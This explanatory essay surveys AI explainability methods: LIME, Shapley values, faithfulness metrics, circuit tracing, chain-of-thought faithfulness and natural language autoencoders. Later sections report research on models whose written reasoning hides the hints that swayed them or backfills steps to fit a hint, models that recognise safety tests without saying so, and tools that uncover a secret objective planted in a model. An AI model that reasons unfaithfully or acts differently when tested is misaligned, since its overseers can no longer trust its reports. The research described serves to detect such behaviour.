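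Jacovi and Goldberg apply the same standard to models that supposedly explain themselves. Many language models compute attention weights, which control how much each word influences the processing of another. Some researchers treated these weights as a built-in explanation until experiments cast doubt on that view. Jacovi and Goldberg also think it unproductive to keep proving that individual methods are not perfectly faithful, because any explanation simpler than the model loses information and will be wrong for some inputs. They would rather know how faithful a method is for a particular model, task and range of inputs.

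### How LIME fits a local surrogate

LIME is an attempt to be faithful over a small range of inputs. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to work with any model, because it needs only the model's outputs. It has five steps:

1. Divide the input into parts that a person would recognise, such as the words of an email or patches of a photograph.
2. Make many copies of the input, each with a random selection of parts removed.
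3. Run the black box on each copy and record the output.
4. Give each copy a weight that is larger the more closely it resembles the original.
5. Fit a linear formula, with no more than a chosen number of parts in it, that predicts the recorded outputs.

In symbols, the explanation of input *x* is

ξ(*x*) = arg min over *g* of: *L*(*f*, *g*, π) + Ω(*g*)

where *f* is the black box, *g* is a candidate formula, and Ω(*g*) is a penalty for complexity. *L* measures how badly the formula fits near *x*:

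*L* = Σ π(*z*) × (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*′))²

Each *z* is an altered copy of the original *x*, and *z*′ lists the parts it still contains. The weight π(*z*) = exp(−*D*(*x*, *z*)²/σ²) shrinks as the distance *D* between the copy and the original grows, and σ sets how quickly.

The objection about process applies to LIME too, because *L* compares only outputs. But LIME has an advantage over the missed-payments surrogate because its altered copies separate features that nearly always occur together in the records, such as the postcode and the missed payments.

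Ribeiro and colleagues showed how useful LIME's explanations can be with a classifier that labelled online posts as being about Christianity or atheism. The classifier was right on 94 per cent of posts outside its training data. LIME's explanation of one output gave large weights to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism class.

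LIME's developers describe two ways it can fail. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", no list of patches can explain the label, because the tone belongs to the whole picture. And if the model's outputs change in a complicated way even close to the input *x*, there may be no faithful linear formula. They suggest measuring how well the formula fits the altered copies of *x* and showing users the result.

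### How Shapley values share out a score

Even a very simple model can be hard to explain with a linear formula. Suppose a lender's model outputs 1 (refusal) for anyone who has a default flag, an address flag or both, and 0 (approval) for everyone else. If an applicant has both flags, either one alone would have been enough for refusal, so it is unclear how much of the refusal is due to each.

Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, answer by averaging over orders. Start with an applicant who has no flags and add them one at a time. If the default flag comes first, it raises the output from 0 to 1 and the address flag then adds nothing. In the other order, the address flag gets all the credit. Averaged over the two orders, each flag gets ½. The general formula for feature *i*, where *F* is the set of all features, is

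φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! × (|*F*| − |*S*| − 1)! / |*F*|! ] × [ *f*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *f*(*S*) ]

The sum runs over every set *S* of the other features. The last bracket is the change in output from adding *i* to *S*, and the fraction with factorials is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proved that this is the only additive attribution with three properties:

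- The attributions and the starting value add up to the model's output for this input.
- A feature that is missing from the input gets zero.
- If the model changes so that a feature contributes more, or just as much, whatever the other features are, its attribution does not fall.

LIME in its usual form lacks at least one of these. In the two-flag case, an ordinary linear fit that counts all four combinations of flags equally produces a starting value of 0.25 and a weight of 0.5 for each flag. For this applicant, these add up to 1.25, but the model's output is 1. Lundberg and Lee worked out how to weight the altered copies so that LIME's regression returns Shapley values, and called the resulting method SHAP.

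Most models cannot run with a feature missing, so *f*(*S*) needs a definition. Lundberg and Lee use the average output over the possible values of the missing features, and in practice often assume that the features are independent. Other definitions give different Shapley values, so the proof does not establish a single correct explanation. The numbers are also easy to misread. An applicant who sees ½ beside each flag might expect that clearing one would get them halfway to approval, but the decision would stay the same.

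### Three metrics and a disagreement

Several metrics test an explanation by altering the input and watching the model's score *s*, which here is the score for the output that the explanation is about. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* introduced infidelity, which, despite its name, is not the opposite of fidelity as defined above. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) applies it to attributions, and it measures how well they predict changes in the score:

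infidelity = average over *I* of ( φ · *I* − [ *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* − *I*) ] )²

*I* is a change to the input, drawn from a distribution the tester chooses. The product φ · *I* is the drop in score that the attributions predict, and the term in square brackets is the actual drop. Lower values of the measure are better.

The other two metrics come from *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for models that process text. They apply to explanations that select a set *R* of words or features as the important ones:

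sufficiency = *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* with only *R*)

comprehensiveness = *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* without *R*)

If *R* is enough to produce the output, keeping only *R* should barely change the model's score, so a low sufficiency score is good. If the output depends on *R*, removing *R* should lower the model's score, so a high comprehensiveness score is good.

Suppose the explanation of the two-flag refusal names only the default flag. With only that flag, the model still refuses, so sufficiency is 1 − 1 = 0, the best possible score. Without it, the model still refuses because the address flag remains, so comprehensiveness is also 1 − 1 = 0, the worst possible score. The table adds two other explanations and gives infidelity for two choices of *I*. An explanation that names one flag gives that flag an attribution of 1 and the other an attribution of 0.

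| Explanation | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) | Infidelity, removing one flag at a time | Infidelity, removing both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default flag only (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | ½ | 0 |
| Both flags equally (½, ½) | 0 | 1 | ¼ | 0 |
| Neither flag (0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

When infidelity is measured with single removals, the best-scoring explanation of the refusal is that neither flag contributed to it. This explanation is absurd, but it correctly predicts that removing either flag alone makes no difference.

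Deleting words from a sentence can produce an input unlike anything in the training data, so the model's response may reveal little about how it treats normal sentences. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) cites work in which researchers inflated sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores without changing the model's predictions or the explanations.

### One relation, incompletely specified

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, ask why such metrics disagree. They describe any test of this type by three choices:

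- which altered inputs to compare with the original
- which response by the model counts in the explanation's favour
- how to combine the results into one number, for example by taking the mean.

They rewrote eight published metrics in this form without changing how any of them ranks explanations. They also constructed a model with four features and three attributions for the same output. Infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness each rank a different attribution highest, so a developer who can choose the metric can choose which explanation scores best.

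They argue that faithfulness is a single relation between an explanation and a model, but an incompletely specified one. Everyone agrees that the explanation should be accurate about the model. But the explanation "the default flag" could mean that the flag was enough for a refusal, which is true, or that the refusal depended on it, which is false. We can't test the explanation until someone specifies which is meant. They reject the view that the metrics are imperfect measurements of one quantity. The two-flag case supports them, because we know everything about that model and the scores still conflict.

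They also argue that researchers do not have rival concepts of faithfulness, because all eight metrics check a claim against the model's scores. This argument is weaker because their framework admits only tests that use those scores, so the common standard partly results from what they chose to include. They themselves mention a possible rival concept, under which an explanation is faithful only if the model's internal computation actually runs through it, and they limit their conclusion to attributions and selected features.

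### A bank's refusal notices

If the right metric depends on what an explanation means, the setting in which people use the explanation may help to choose the metric. Shanklin and colleagues test this idea on the notices in which US lenders must state the principal reasons for refusing credit. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed a way to choose these reasons in 2022, and the bank later filed a patent application for it. Their procedure groups related features into factors, such as credit history, and compares the applicant with a reference profile that the model would approve. It then uses a version of Shapley values to divide the difference in score among the factors, and the factors with the largest shares become the stated reasons.

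The choice of reference profile is fairly easy to settle. The bank's researchers illustrated the procedure with a strong applicant, at the favourable 75th percentile on every feature. Shanklin and colleagues argue for an applicant close to the approval threshold, because the notice should explain why the lender refused this person rather than approved them. Comparison with an outstanding applicant could draw attention to weaknesses that many approved borrowers share. The procedure already allows a reference close to the threshold.

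Factors that act together are harder to explain. In one of their examples, a short credit history and heavy use of available credit together add 4 to the score for refusal, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. Shapley values assign 2 to each of the combined factors, so a notice with room for two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. But correcting either the short history or the heavy credit use would lower the score by the full 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice. If the record of credit use was wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

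Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone would solve this problem but create another. In a case like the two flags, changing either flag alone has no effect, so the notice would list neither. Shanklin and colleagues leave the choice open. Part of the difficulty comes from insisting on ranking factors separately. A notice could give "short credit history combined with heavy use of credit" as one reason, or state that either flag is enough for refusal, and both statements would be accurate.

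### Changing "Texas" to "California"

None of these tests examines the model's internal computation. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to describe what happens inside a neural network in terms that people can follow. In one of the field's best-known experiments, reported in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by Anthropic. They gave it the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it correctly continued with "Austin". They wanted to know whether the model first worked out that Dallas is in Texas or had memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

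Individual neurons are hard to interpret because most of them respond to many unrelated things, so the researchers trained a replacement model that imitates parts of the original using up to 30 million internal features. These features are units inside the network, unlike the input features of a loan application, and many of them respond to one recognisable concept. The researchers used the replacement model to graph which features had influenced which others. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to promote the answer "Austin".

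The graph was only a hypothesis about the original model, so the researchers tested it by changing feature activity in that model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, activity in the Texas features fell and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for "capital", the Texas features stayed largely unchanged. They then replaced Dallas with Oakland in the sentence to find the California features. When they returned to the Dallas sentence, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

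This is good evidence that the answer depended on an internal representation of Texas. A memorised link from Dallas to Austin would have no such intermediate step to change. The result also goes beyond fidelity, because it concerns what the model does when someone alters an intermediate step in its computation, and the graph could have failed this test. Lindsey and colleagues named and grouped the features before measuring the effects, so they are less likely to have fitted their explanation to the results.

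Lindsey and colleagues report that the two-step route exists alongside a shortcut, so the experiment does not show that the two-step route was the only way the model reached the answer. It also does not show that the model answers other questions in a similar way. Their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from those successes.

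### What a replacement model leaves open

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe the method in detail and acknowledge its main weakness. For each prompt, they add correction terms to the replacement model so that its internal activity and output exactly match the original's. As with the two alarm programs, this does not guarantee that the two models use the same mechanisms, even though the match includes internal activity.

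They measured the difference by making the same change in both models and comparing the effects. One layer later, the effects were similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean exactly the same direction), but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. The graph is therefore more reliable for the next few steps of a computation than for a long chain of steps.

The graph omits some of the computation because the method takes the model's attention patterns as given and does not explain how they arise. When the researchers asked in what year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, the graph traced the answer "B" to a feature that marks text following the correct option's letter. It did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct, which is the part a reader would most want explained. The correction terms also leave a gap because nobody can interpret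 them. In a disguised request for harmful software, they made up almost all of the graph at the disguised words.

Interventions partly address this weakness. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that the manipulated features belong to the replacement model, but the original model produces the answer "Sacramento". If the replacement misrepresented the original, the effects it predicted would tend not to appear. Šekrst and Geld conclude that the intervention reduces the dependence on the replacement model but does not remove it. The test is also coarse, because researchers usually alter whole groups of features at once and try several layers, then keep the one with the largest effect. Ameisen and colleagues say that their graphs make much finer predictions than such experiments can check.

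### Several mechanisms for the same evidence

More than one explanation could pass every intervention test. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data and the assumptions allow only one value for it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether explanations of a network's mechanism are identifiable. They used networks small enough for a computer to check every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed the same function as the alarm, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

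They searched the network in two ways. First, they looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that still gave every correct output after they removed everything else. They found 85, and when they tried to interpret each one as a series of logical steps, they found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit that were consistent with its activity. Second, they started with two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that could be carrying out the steps. A match counted only if it predicted the output correctly under every swap of an intermediate value, the same kind of test as replacing Texas with California. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

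The first search tests for sufficiency, so many of its results are unsurprising. A network with redundant parts contains many subsets that are each enough, just as either flag is enough for a refusal. The 159 matches are more troubling because they passed an intervention test. The median number of explanations also rose as the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, from 38 to 910,000 in the first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. Training a network on more tasks at once, up to about four, reduced the number, perhaps because it left less spare capacity.

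Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models may behave differently, and later studies have begun to test this. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) examined openly available Pythia language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and found circuits with different structures but interchangeable functions. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in language models from three families. Alternative explanations were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

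Sometimes two explanations are equally simple, so preferring the simplest does not decide between them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example in which two minimal explanations are mirror images of each other. Similarly, "the default flag" and "the address flag" are equally short and equally sufficient. The paper concludes that anyone who claims to have found the algorithm a network really uses must first show that the evidence rules out the alternatives.

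A more pragmatic researcher may not mind having several explanations if each one predicts the model's behaviour and allows people to control it. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, that posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions. The comparison holds for a network only if its rival circuits are interchangeable. *Explanation Multiplicity* varied seven choices that an analyst could reasonably make when searching for a circuit, and the resulting circuits were not interchangeable. Two competent analysts could therefore give a regulator accounts of the same model that support different predictions of its behaviour.

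## Can an explanation that a language model gives in words be trusted?

Tracing a circuit takes a lot of work for every prompt, and few people outside the field can read the result. Explanations in ordinary sentences are more convenient, and language models can produce them. A model may write out its reasoning before it answers, or explain its answer afterwards if a user asks. Researchers have also trained models to translate another model's internal activity into text. Almost anyone can read such explanations, so the main doubt is whether they are faithful.

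### Reasoning written before the answer

A chain of thought is the reasoning text that a language model writes before its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model working out the perimeter of a right-angled triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. The model writes that the third side is √(5² + 12²) = 13 cm, adds the three sides and answers 30 cm.

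The steps that a language model writes out can help it reach an answer. The model produces one word or fragment at a time, and everything it has written so far is part of the input for the next one. Once an intermediate result such as "13" is in the text, later steps can use it, and models that write out their steps often answer more questions correctly. But the network also does a lot of computation before each word, and training can reward a correct answer whether or not the text describes how the network reached it.

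The hint test checks whether a model's chain of thought mentions a cue that changed its answer. A researcher asks the model a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a cue in the prompt, such as a remark that a professor favours option B. If the answer changes to B, the cue made the difference, and a faithful chain of thought should mention it. The researcher counts how often the cue is mentioned in these cases.

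In an early test, published in 2023, Turpin and colleagues reordered the multiple-choice options in the prompt's example questions so that the correct one was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed this pattern even when it led to a wrong answer, and their accuracy fell by up to 36 per cent. Their chains of thought never mentioned the pattern and contained detailed arguments for the wrong answers. In 2025 Chen and colleagues put explicit hints in the prompts of two newer models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 per cent, according to Barez and colleagues.

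A chain of thought can also contain steps that the model made up to fit a hint. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, who ran the Texas experiment, gave a model a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4, and it wrote a derivation that ended in 4. Their analysis of the model's internal activity showed that it had worked backwards from the hint to find an intermediate value, 0.8, that would lead to 4. A reader would assume that the model had calculated the 0.8 from the problem.

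The 2025 percentages are easy to over-interpret because a chain of thought may leave out a hint and still contain other steps that influenced the answer. Barez and colleagues acknowledge research which found that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness. The test is also becoming less useful, because it works only when a hint sways the model, and Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that this happens less often as models improve. If a model ignores the hints, researchers can't use the test to measure its faithfulness, even if its reasoning text is unfaithful on other questions.

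### When the answer depends on the written steps

Barez and colleagues set four conditions for a faithful chain of thought, which the triangle can illustrate:

- **Causal relevance.** Changing a step should change the answer. If someone replaces 13 with 16 and the model still answers 30, that step made no difference.
- **Causal dependence.** The answer should come from the reasoning and not from something the text leaves out. If the prompt contains the false statement that the sides add up to 32, a model may copy 32 into its last step without mentioning where it came from.
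- **Completeness.** The text should include every factor that was critical to the answer, though not every internal computation.
- **Soundness.** The reasoning should meet the standards of its field, such as logic or law.

The last condition does not belong with the others, because it concerns whether an argument is good, which is a question of justification rather than faithfulness. Barez and colleagues say that it is not a strict requirement, since a model can reason badly, but they then call all four conditions jointly necessary.

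Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer by editing the text. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short or inserted errors, and the models often gave the same answer anyway. Arcuschin and colleagues found that models also recover from their own errors. In the triangle problem, for example, a model may calculate the third side as 16, then add "the hypotenuse length of 13" two lines later without comment. The correct number must have come from a computation that the text does not show.

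A careful reader could notice that mistake because the text contradicts itself. But if the model has memorised the answer, or reached it by a shortcut, the chain of thought may be coherent throughout. Barez and colleagues conclude that only examining the model's internals can detect this, so a reader who has only the text cannot tell which steps mattered. Evidence from ordinary use supports this. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for the causes of surprising outputs by changing the prompts. With reasoning models, they found many outputs whose cause was hard to predict even after reading the chain of thought.

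The written steps in a chain of thought matter most when the model cannot reach the answer without them. If a calculation is too long for the network to finish before it writes the next word, it has to write some intermediate results into the text. On an easy question, the network may have computed its answer before it writes the first step, and Barez and colleagues think that the text is then especially likely to differ from the real process. The written steps are therefore better evidence of how the model reached its answer when the problem is hard for the model than when it is easy.

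Unfortunately, fewer problems are hard for newer models. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is less useful for monitoring than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A newer model may therefore solve a problem without writing down any of the reasoning that an older model had to write out.

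Many researchers nevertheless rely on this text. Barez and colleagues collected 1,000 papers on chain of thought from 2024 and 2025 and used the language model GPT-4o to classify what each one claimed. In 21.7 per cent of the papers, the method or a safety argument depended on the chain of thought being an accurate account of the model's computation. The share was 40 per cent among papers on medical AI, although there were only 35 of those.

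Barez and colleagues recommend using chains of thought for communication and monitoring, but checking them by other means before treating them as explanations. This is sensible, partly because a chain of thought is better at revealing a problem than at ruling one out. If a lender's language model gives the applicant's postcode as a reason for refusal in its chain of thought, an auditor has good grounds to investigate. If the chain of thought mentions only missed payments, the auditor has learned very little about the role of the postcode.

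### Adding 36 and 59

People more often ask for an explanation after they have seen the answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues compared one such explanation with what the model had done. They traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 and found that it combined two parallel routes to reach 95. One estimated the total, using internal features for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. The other worked out the last digit exactly, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 always ends in 5.

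When the researchers asked the model how it got this result, it described the method schools teach, which is to add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the one and then add the tens. It described no step that corresponded to the estimate. This is probably because the model learned to add and to explain addition from different evidence. Any procedure that gives the right total would let it predict the number after an equals sign, but to predict how an explanation of a sum continues, it had to imitate people, who carry the one.

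The reply is a good justification, because carrying the one proves that 36 + 59 = 95, and it would help a child who asked how to do the sum. It would also let someone predict the model's answers to other sums, as long as the model gets them right. But it would mislead an engineer who wanted to know why the model got another sum wrong. The engineer would look for a forgotten carry, when the actual fault might be a poor estimate.

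### Do self-explanations help to predict a model?

If self-explanations often misdescribe the process, they may still contain information about what a model will do next. Mayne and colleagues tested this with 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Their procedure had five steps:

1. Give a model a short description of a case, such as a patient with chest pain, and record its yes-or-no answer and its explanation.
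2. Take a similar case from the same dataset, with at most two features changed.
3. Ask a second model, the predictor, how the first model will answer the new case. The predictor sees the original case and answer but not the explanation.
4. Ask the predictor again, this time with the explanation.
5. Put the new case to the first model and check both predictions.

The score is the share of the predictor's errors that the explanation removes:

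normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If a predictor gets 70 of 100 cases right without the explanations and 79 right with them, the explanations have removed 9 of its 30 errors, a normalised gain of 30 per cent. Explanations that make the predictions worse get a negative score.

Mayne and colleagues used 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas, and averaged the results of five predictors. Every model's explanations made the predictions more accurate, by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points, or a normalised gain of 11 to about 37 per cent. The conclusion was the same when the researchers used chains of thought instead of the explanations written for users. The normalised gain varied widely by subject, averaging 42.8 per cent for predictions of diabetes but only 6 per cent for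 moral dilemmas.

Depending on the model, about 5 to 15 per cent of the explanations misled all five predictors into giving the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, a self-driving car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, and explained that when the numbers were equal it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. That contradicts the stated principle, but a preference for sparing women would account for both choices.

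Mayne and colleagues found little sign that models are especially likely to hide their use of sensitive characteristics. When models predicted people's incomes, changes in education or occupation made a misleading explanation more likely, but changes in sex, race or age did not. The explanations seem to fail mostly because the models describe their use of relevant features badly.

An explanation can improve predictions of a model's answers without describing how the model reached them. Any sensible remark about heart disease might help a predictor guess how a competent model will judge the next patient. Mayne and colleagues tested for this by replacing each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The table shows the normalised gain with the original explanations and with the replacements.

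| Model family | With the model's own explanations | With explanations by other models |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The models' own explanations were better in every family, and Mayne and colleagues infer that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But the advantage is small, because other models given only one of the model's answers produced explanations about nine-tenths as useful. Most of the benefit therefore comes from general good sense about the subject, which any capable model can provide. The rest could come from self-knowledge, or from the same training having shaped both the model's answers and what it identifies as important in such cases.

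These results support limited trust. A model's explanations are worth reading for someone who wants to predict its answers to similar cases, because they help on average. But a patient or a loan applicant cares about one decision, and can't tell whether the explanation for it is one of the misleading ones. The experiment also used language models as the predictors, so it doesn't show how much the explanations would help people.

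### Turning internal activity into text

Both kinds of explanation so far depend on what a model writes about itself. A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, bypasses this by translating the model's activations, which are the lists of numbers that a network computes as it processes each word. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built NLAs for several of Anthropic's Claude models. An NLA consists of two models, both of which start as copies of the model under study:

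1. The researchers run the original model on some text and record the activation *h* at one word and one layer.
2. The first copy, the verbaliser, receives *h* in the place where a word would normally go and writes a description *z* of a few short passages.
3. The second copy, the reconstructor, reads only *z* and tries to rebuild *h* from it.
4. Training adjusts the reconstructor to make its result *ĥ* closer to *h*, and rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to a close match.

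The quantity that training reduces is the average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖², the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one. The researchers report success as

variance explained = 1 − (average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

where *h̄* is the average activation. A reconstructor that ignored the description and always returned *h̄* would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The finished NLAs scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

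Nothing in this formula requires the description to be readable or true. Untrained copies of the model produced nonsense, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first had another model, Claude Opus 4.5, read passages of text and guess what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" where each passage ended. The NLA's fluent English comes from training the verbaliser to imitate these guesses. A further penalty kept the verbaliser's later descriptions close to that style.

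Individual details in the descriptions are often false. For a passage about Korean historical records, an NLA named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were more reliable than claims about specifics, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions for several neighbouring words. NLAs made false claims about the text at roughly the same rate throughout training, even as their reconstructions improved.

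### Identifying a state and describing it

Anthropic, which introduced the method to the public, calls an explanation good "if it leads to an accurate reconstruction". Šekrst and Geld object that this standard rewards a description for identifying an activation, whether or not the description is true. They imagine an NLA writing that a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough to reconstruct the activation. Deleting the second claim, or replacing it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would affect the score only as far as it changed the reconstruction. Yet a reader would take the second claim as the explanation.

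Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have some evidence that truth helps reconstruction. Deleting a single true claim from a description harmed reconstruction more, on average, than deleting a false one. Šekrst and Geld reply that all of these claims were about the input text, not about what the model was doing with it. Deleting a false claim on a related topic also harmed reconstruction more than deleting an unrelated one, as one would expect if the reconstructor responds to closeness of topic rather than truth.

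The better evidence comes from checks that do not use the reconstruction score:

- **A rhyme.** Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". At the end of that line, the NLA's description mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, along with the related words, and rebuilt an activation from each version. They then added the difference to the model's real activation. About half the time, the model's second line changed as intended, usually to end in "mouse" or "house".
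- **A reply in Russian.** An early version of the same model sometimes answered English prompts in other languages. The descriptions referred to the language in question long before the model used it. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training examples, and they found some in which someone had translated the prompt into English and left the response in the original language.
- **A wrong tool result.** The model reported the answer to a sum as 491 although a deliberately faulty tool had returned 492. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 beforehand, and an attribution graph made by a separate method agreed.
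- **A reward for even numbers.** A user asked for an odd number while the system's instructions rewarded even ones, and the model usually gave an even one. The researchers replaced "reward" with "penalty" in the description and added the resulting difference to the activation. The model then gave odd numbers much more often.

The Russian case is convincing because the faulty examples existed whether or not the NLA's descriptions were accurate. In the reward case, the edited description contained no instruction to choose an odd number, so the change cannot have worked simply by promoting a word. Šekrst and Geld accept that the state influenced the choice, but not that it must be the belief about rewards that the developers suggest. The added difference may have worked like a new instruction that even numbers are penalised. The effect is also fragile, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could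 not reproduce the original preference for even numbers through the public version of the model.

Šekrst and Geld have shown that a high reconstruction score does not make a description true, but not that the descriptions are usually false. The independent checks suggest that many capture something real, though each check supports only the particular description it tested. The developers themselves advise reading the descriptions for themes and using them as hypotheses.

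That advice is hardest to follow where the tool would be most useful. Developers want to know whether a model treats a safety test as a test without mentioning it, since it might behave differently in real use, but nobody can observe this directly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for references to testing in descriptions from 16 evaluations. In 10 of them, more than 5 per cent of the transcripts had descriptions that referred to testing, and in 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned testing in its own text. The descriptions referred to testing less often when the researchers made prompts more realistic, and more often when they strengthened the model's internal representation of being tested.

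Šekrst and Geld point out that a state that tracks artificial wording or the format of a benchmark would respond to these changes in the same way. The measure seems to track something that distinguishes tests from real use. The experiments do not settle whether the model represents that it is being watched or only the style of an exam question, and the answer affects what one should expect it to do in a realistic situation.

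### Renaming two parameters

Karvonen and colleagues found a way to test verbal explanations on a large scale without knowing the model's true internal process. They edit the prompt in the way an explanation suggests and check whether the output changes.

In one case, Karvonen and colleagues asked Google's model Gemma-3-27B to explain a short program containing a function with two parameters named "max" and "min". The function multiplies a random fraction by the first, rounds down and adds the second, so with the values 10 and 2 it returns a whole number from 2 to 11. In 26 of 30 responses, the model wrongly described the range as ending at or near the first value. When the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b" and changed nothing else, the error occurred in 1 of 30 responses. The names "upper" and "lower" also triggered the error, but "multiplier" and "offset" did not. The model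 had relied on what the names suggested instead of working through the arithmetic.

They produced thousands of such investigations automatically, at about two dollars each, mostly from real conversations between people and chatbots. The procedure samples 30 responses to each prompt. A second model looks for surprising outputs and runs about 10 to 15 experiments on each one. In every experiment, it edits the prompt, collects 30 new responses and counts how often the surprising output still occurs. Another model then judges whether the experiments support the proposed explanation.

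Karvonen and colleagues rely only on the measured effects of the edits, not on the resulting explanations, because some of those probably miss part of the cause. From each investigation they take up to four claims that a particular edit would change the frequency of an output by at least 30 percentage points. They count a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and leave out the cases in between. They also remove edits that changed several things at once and outputs with no clear cause, such as a story character's name that changes with any small rewording.

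### Three tools that gave no uplift

The claims made it possible to test whether interpretability tools help explain ordinary outputs. Claude Opus 4.8, a strong language model, read a conversation and a claim and estimated the probability that the claim was true. It did this either with the conversation alone or with up to five uses of a tool that reads the studied model's activations. The three tools were NLAs; activation oracles, which answer questions about an activation in words; and sparse autoencoders, which break an activation down into labelled features.

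None of the tools helped Opus 4.8 tell true claims about Gemma-3-27B from false ones. Karvonen and colleagues measured how often it rated a randomly chosen true claim above a randomly chosen false one. On 1,294 claims, access to a tool changed this by between −0.012 and +0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on the tool and its settings, and every result was compatible with no effect. The researchers got the same outcome when they studied a second model and when they used predictors made by OpenAI and Google. Having another model spend a night improving the instructions for each tool didn't help either.

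The content of the NLA descriptions suggests why. They usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that the edit would change and the surprising output, but almost never connected the two. Among claims whose edit did change the output, only 0.6 per cent had a description that explicitly stated that one caused the other. This is close to what one would expect from Šekrst and Geld's argument, because training rewards a description for identifying a state, not for stating what the state does.

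In earlier tests, including one by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, such tools did help investigators uncover a secret objective that researchers had trained into a model. Karvonen and colleagues think those cases were easier. A planted objective shows up in the activations as a topic that isn't in the prompt, so an investigator can look for whatever seems out of place. The cause of an ordinary error is usually something in the prompt, like a parameter name, which the investigator can already see.

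NLAs might still be useful for suggesting hypotheses that nobody would otherwise consider. Karvonen and colleagues tested this on four of the developers' own case studies, including the replies in Russian. They described each behaviour to two older Claude models without giving the cause and asked for five guesses. The NLA's suggested cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60 per cent of attempts, and was often the first. The comparison is slightly unfair to the NLA, since the people who wrote the descriptions knew the answers and may have included details that pointed to them. But it still weakens the claim that the causes were hard to guess without the tool.

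The negative result applies only to tools that read activations. Karvonen and colleagues excluded methods that change a model's internals, such as swapping Texas for California, because using them would come close to running the experiment whose result the predictor was supposed to forecast. Nobody knows how well a perfect tool would do, since the effects of some edits may be impossible to predict without trying them.

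### Training a model to predict itself

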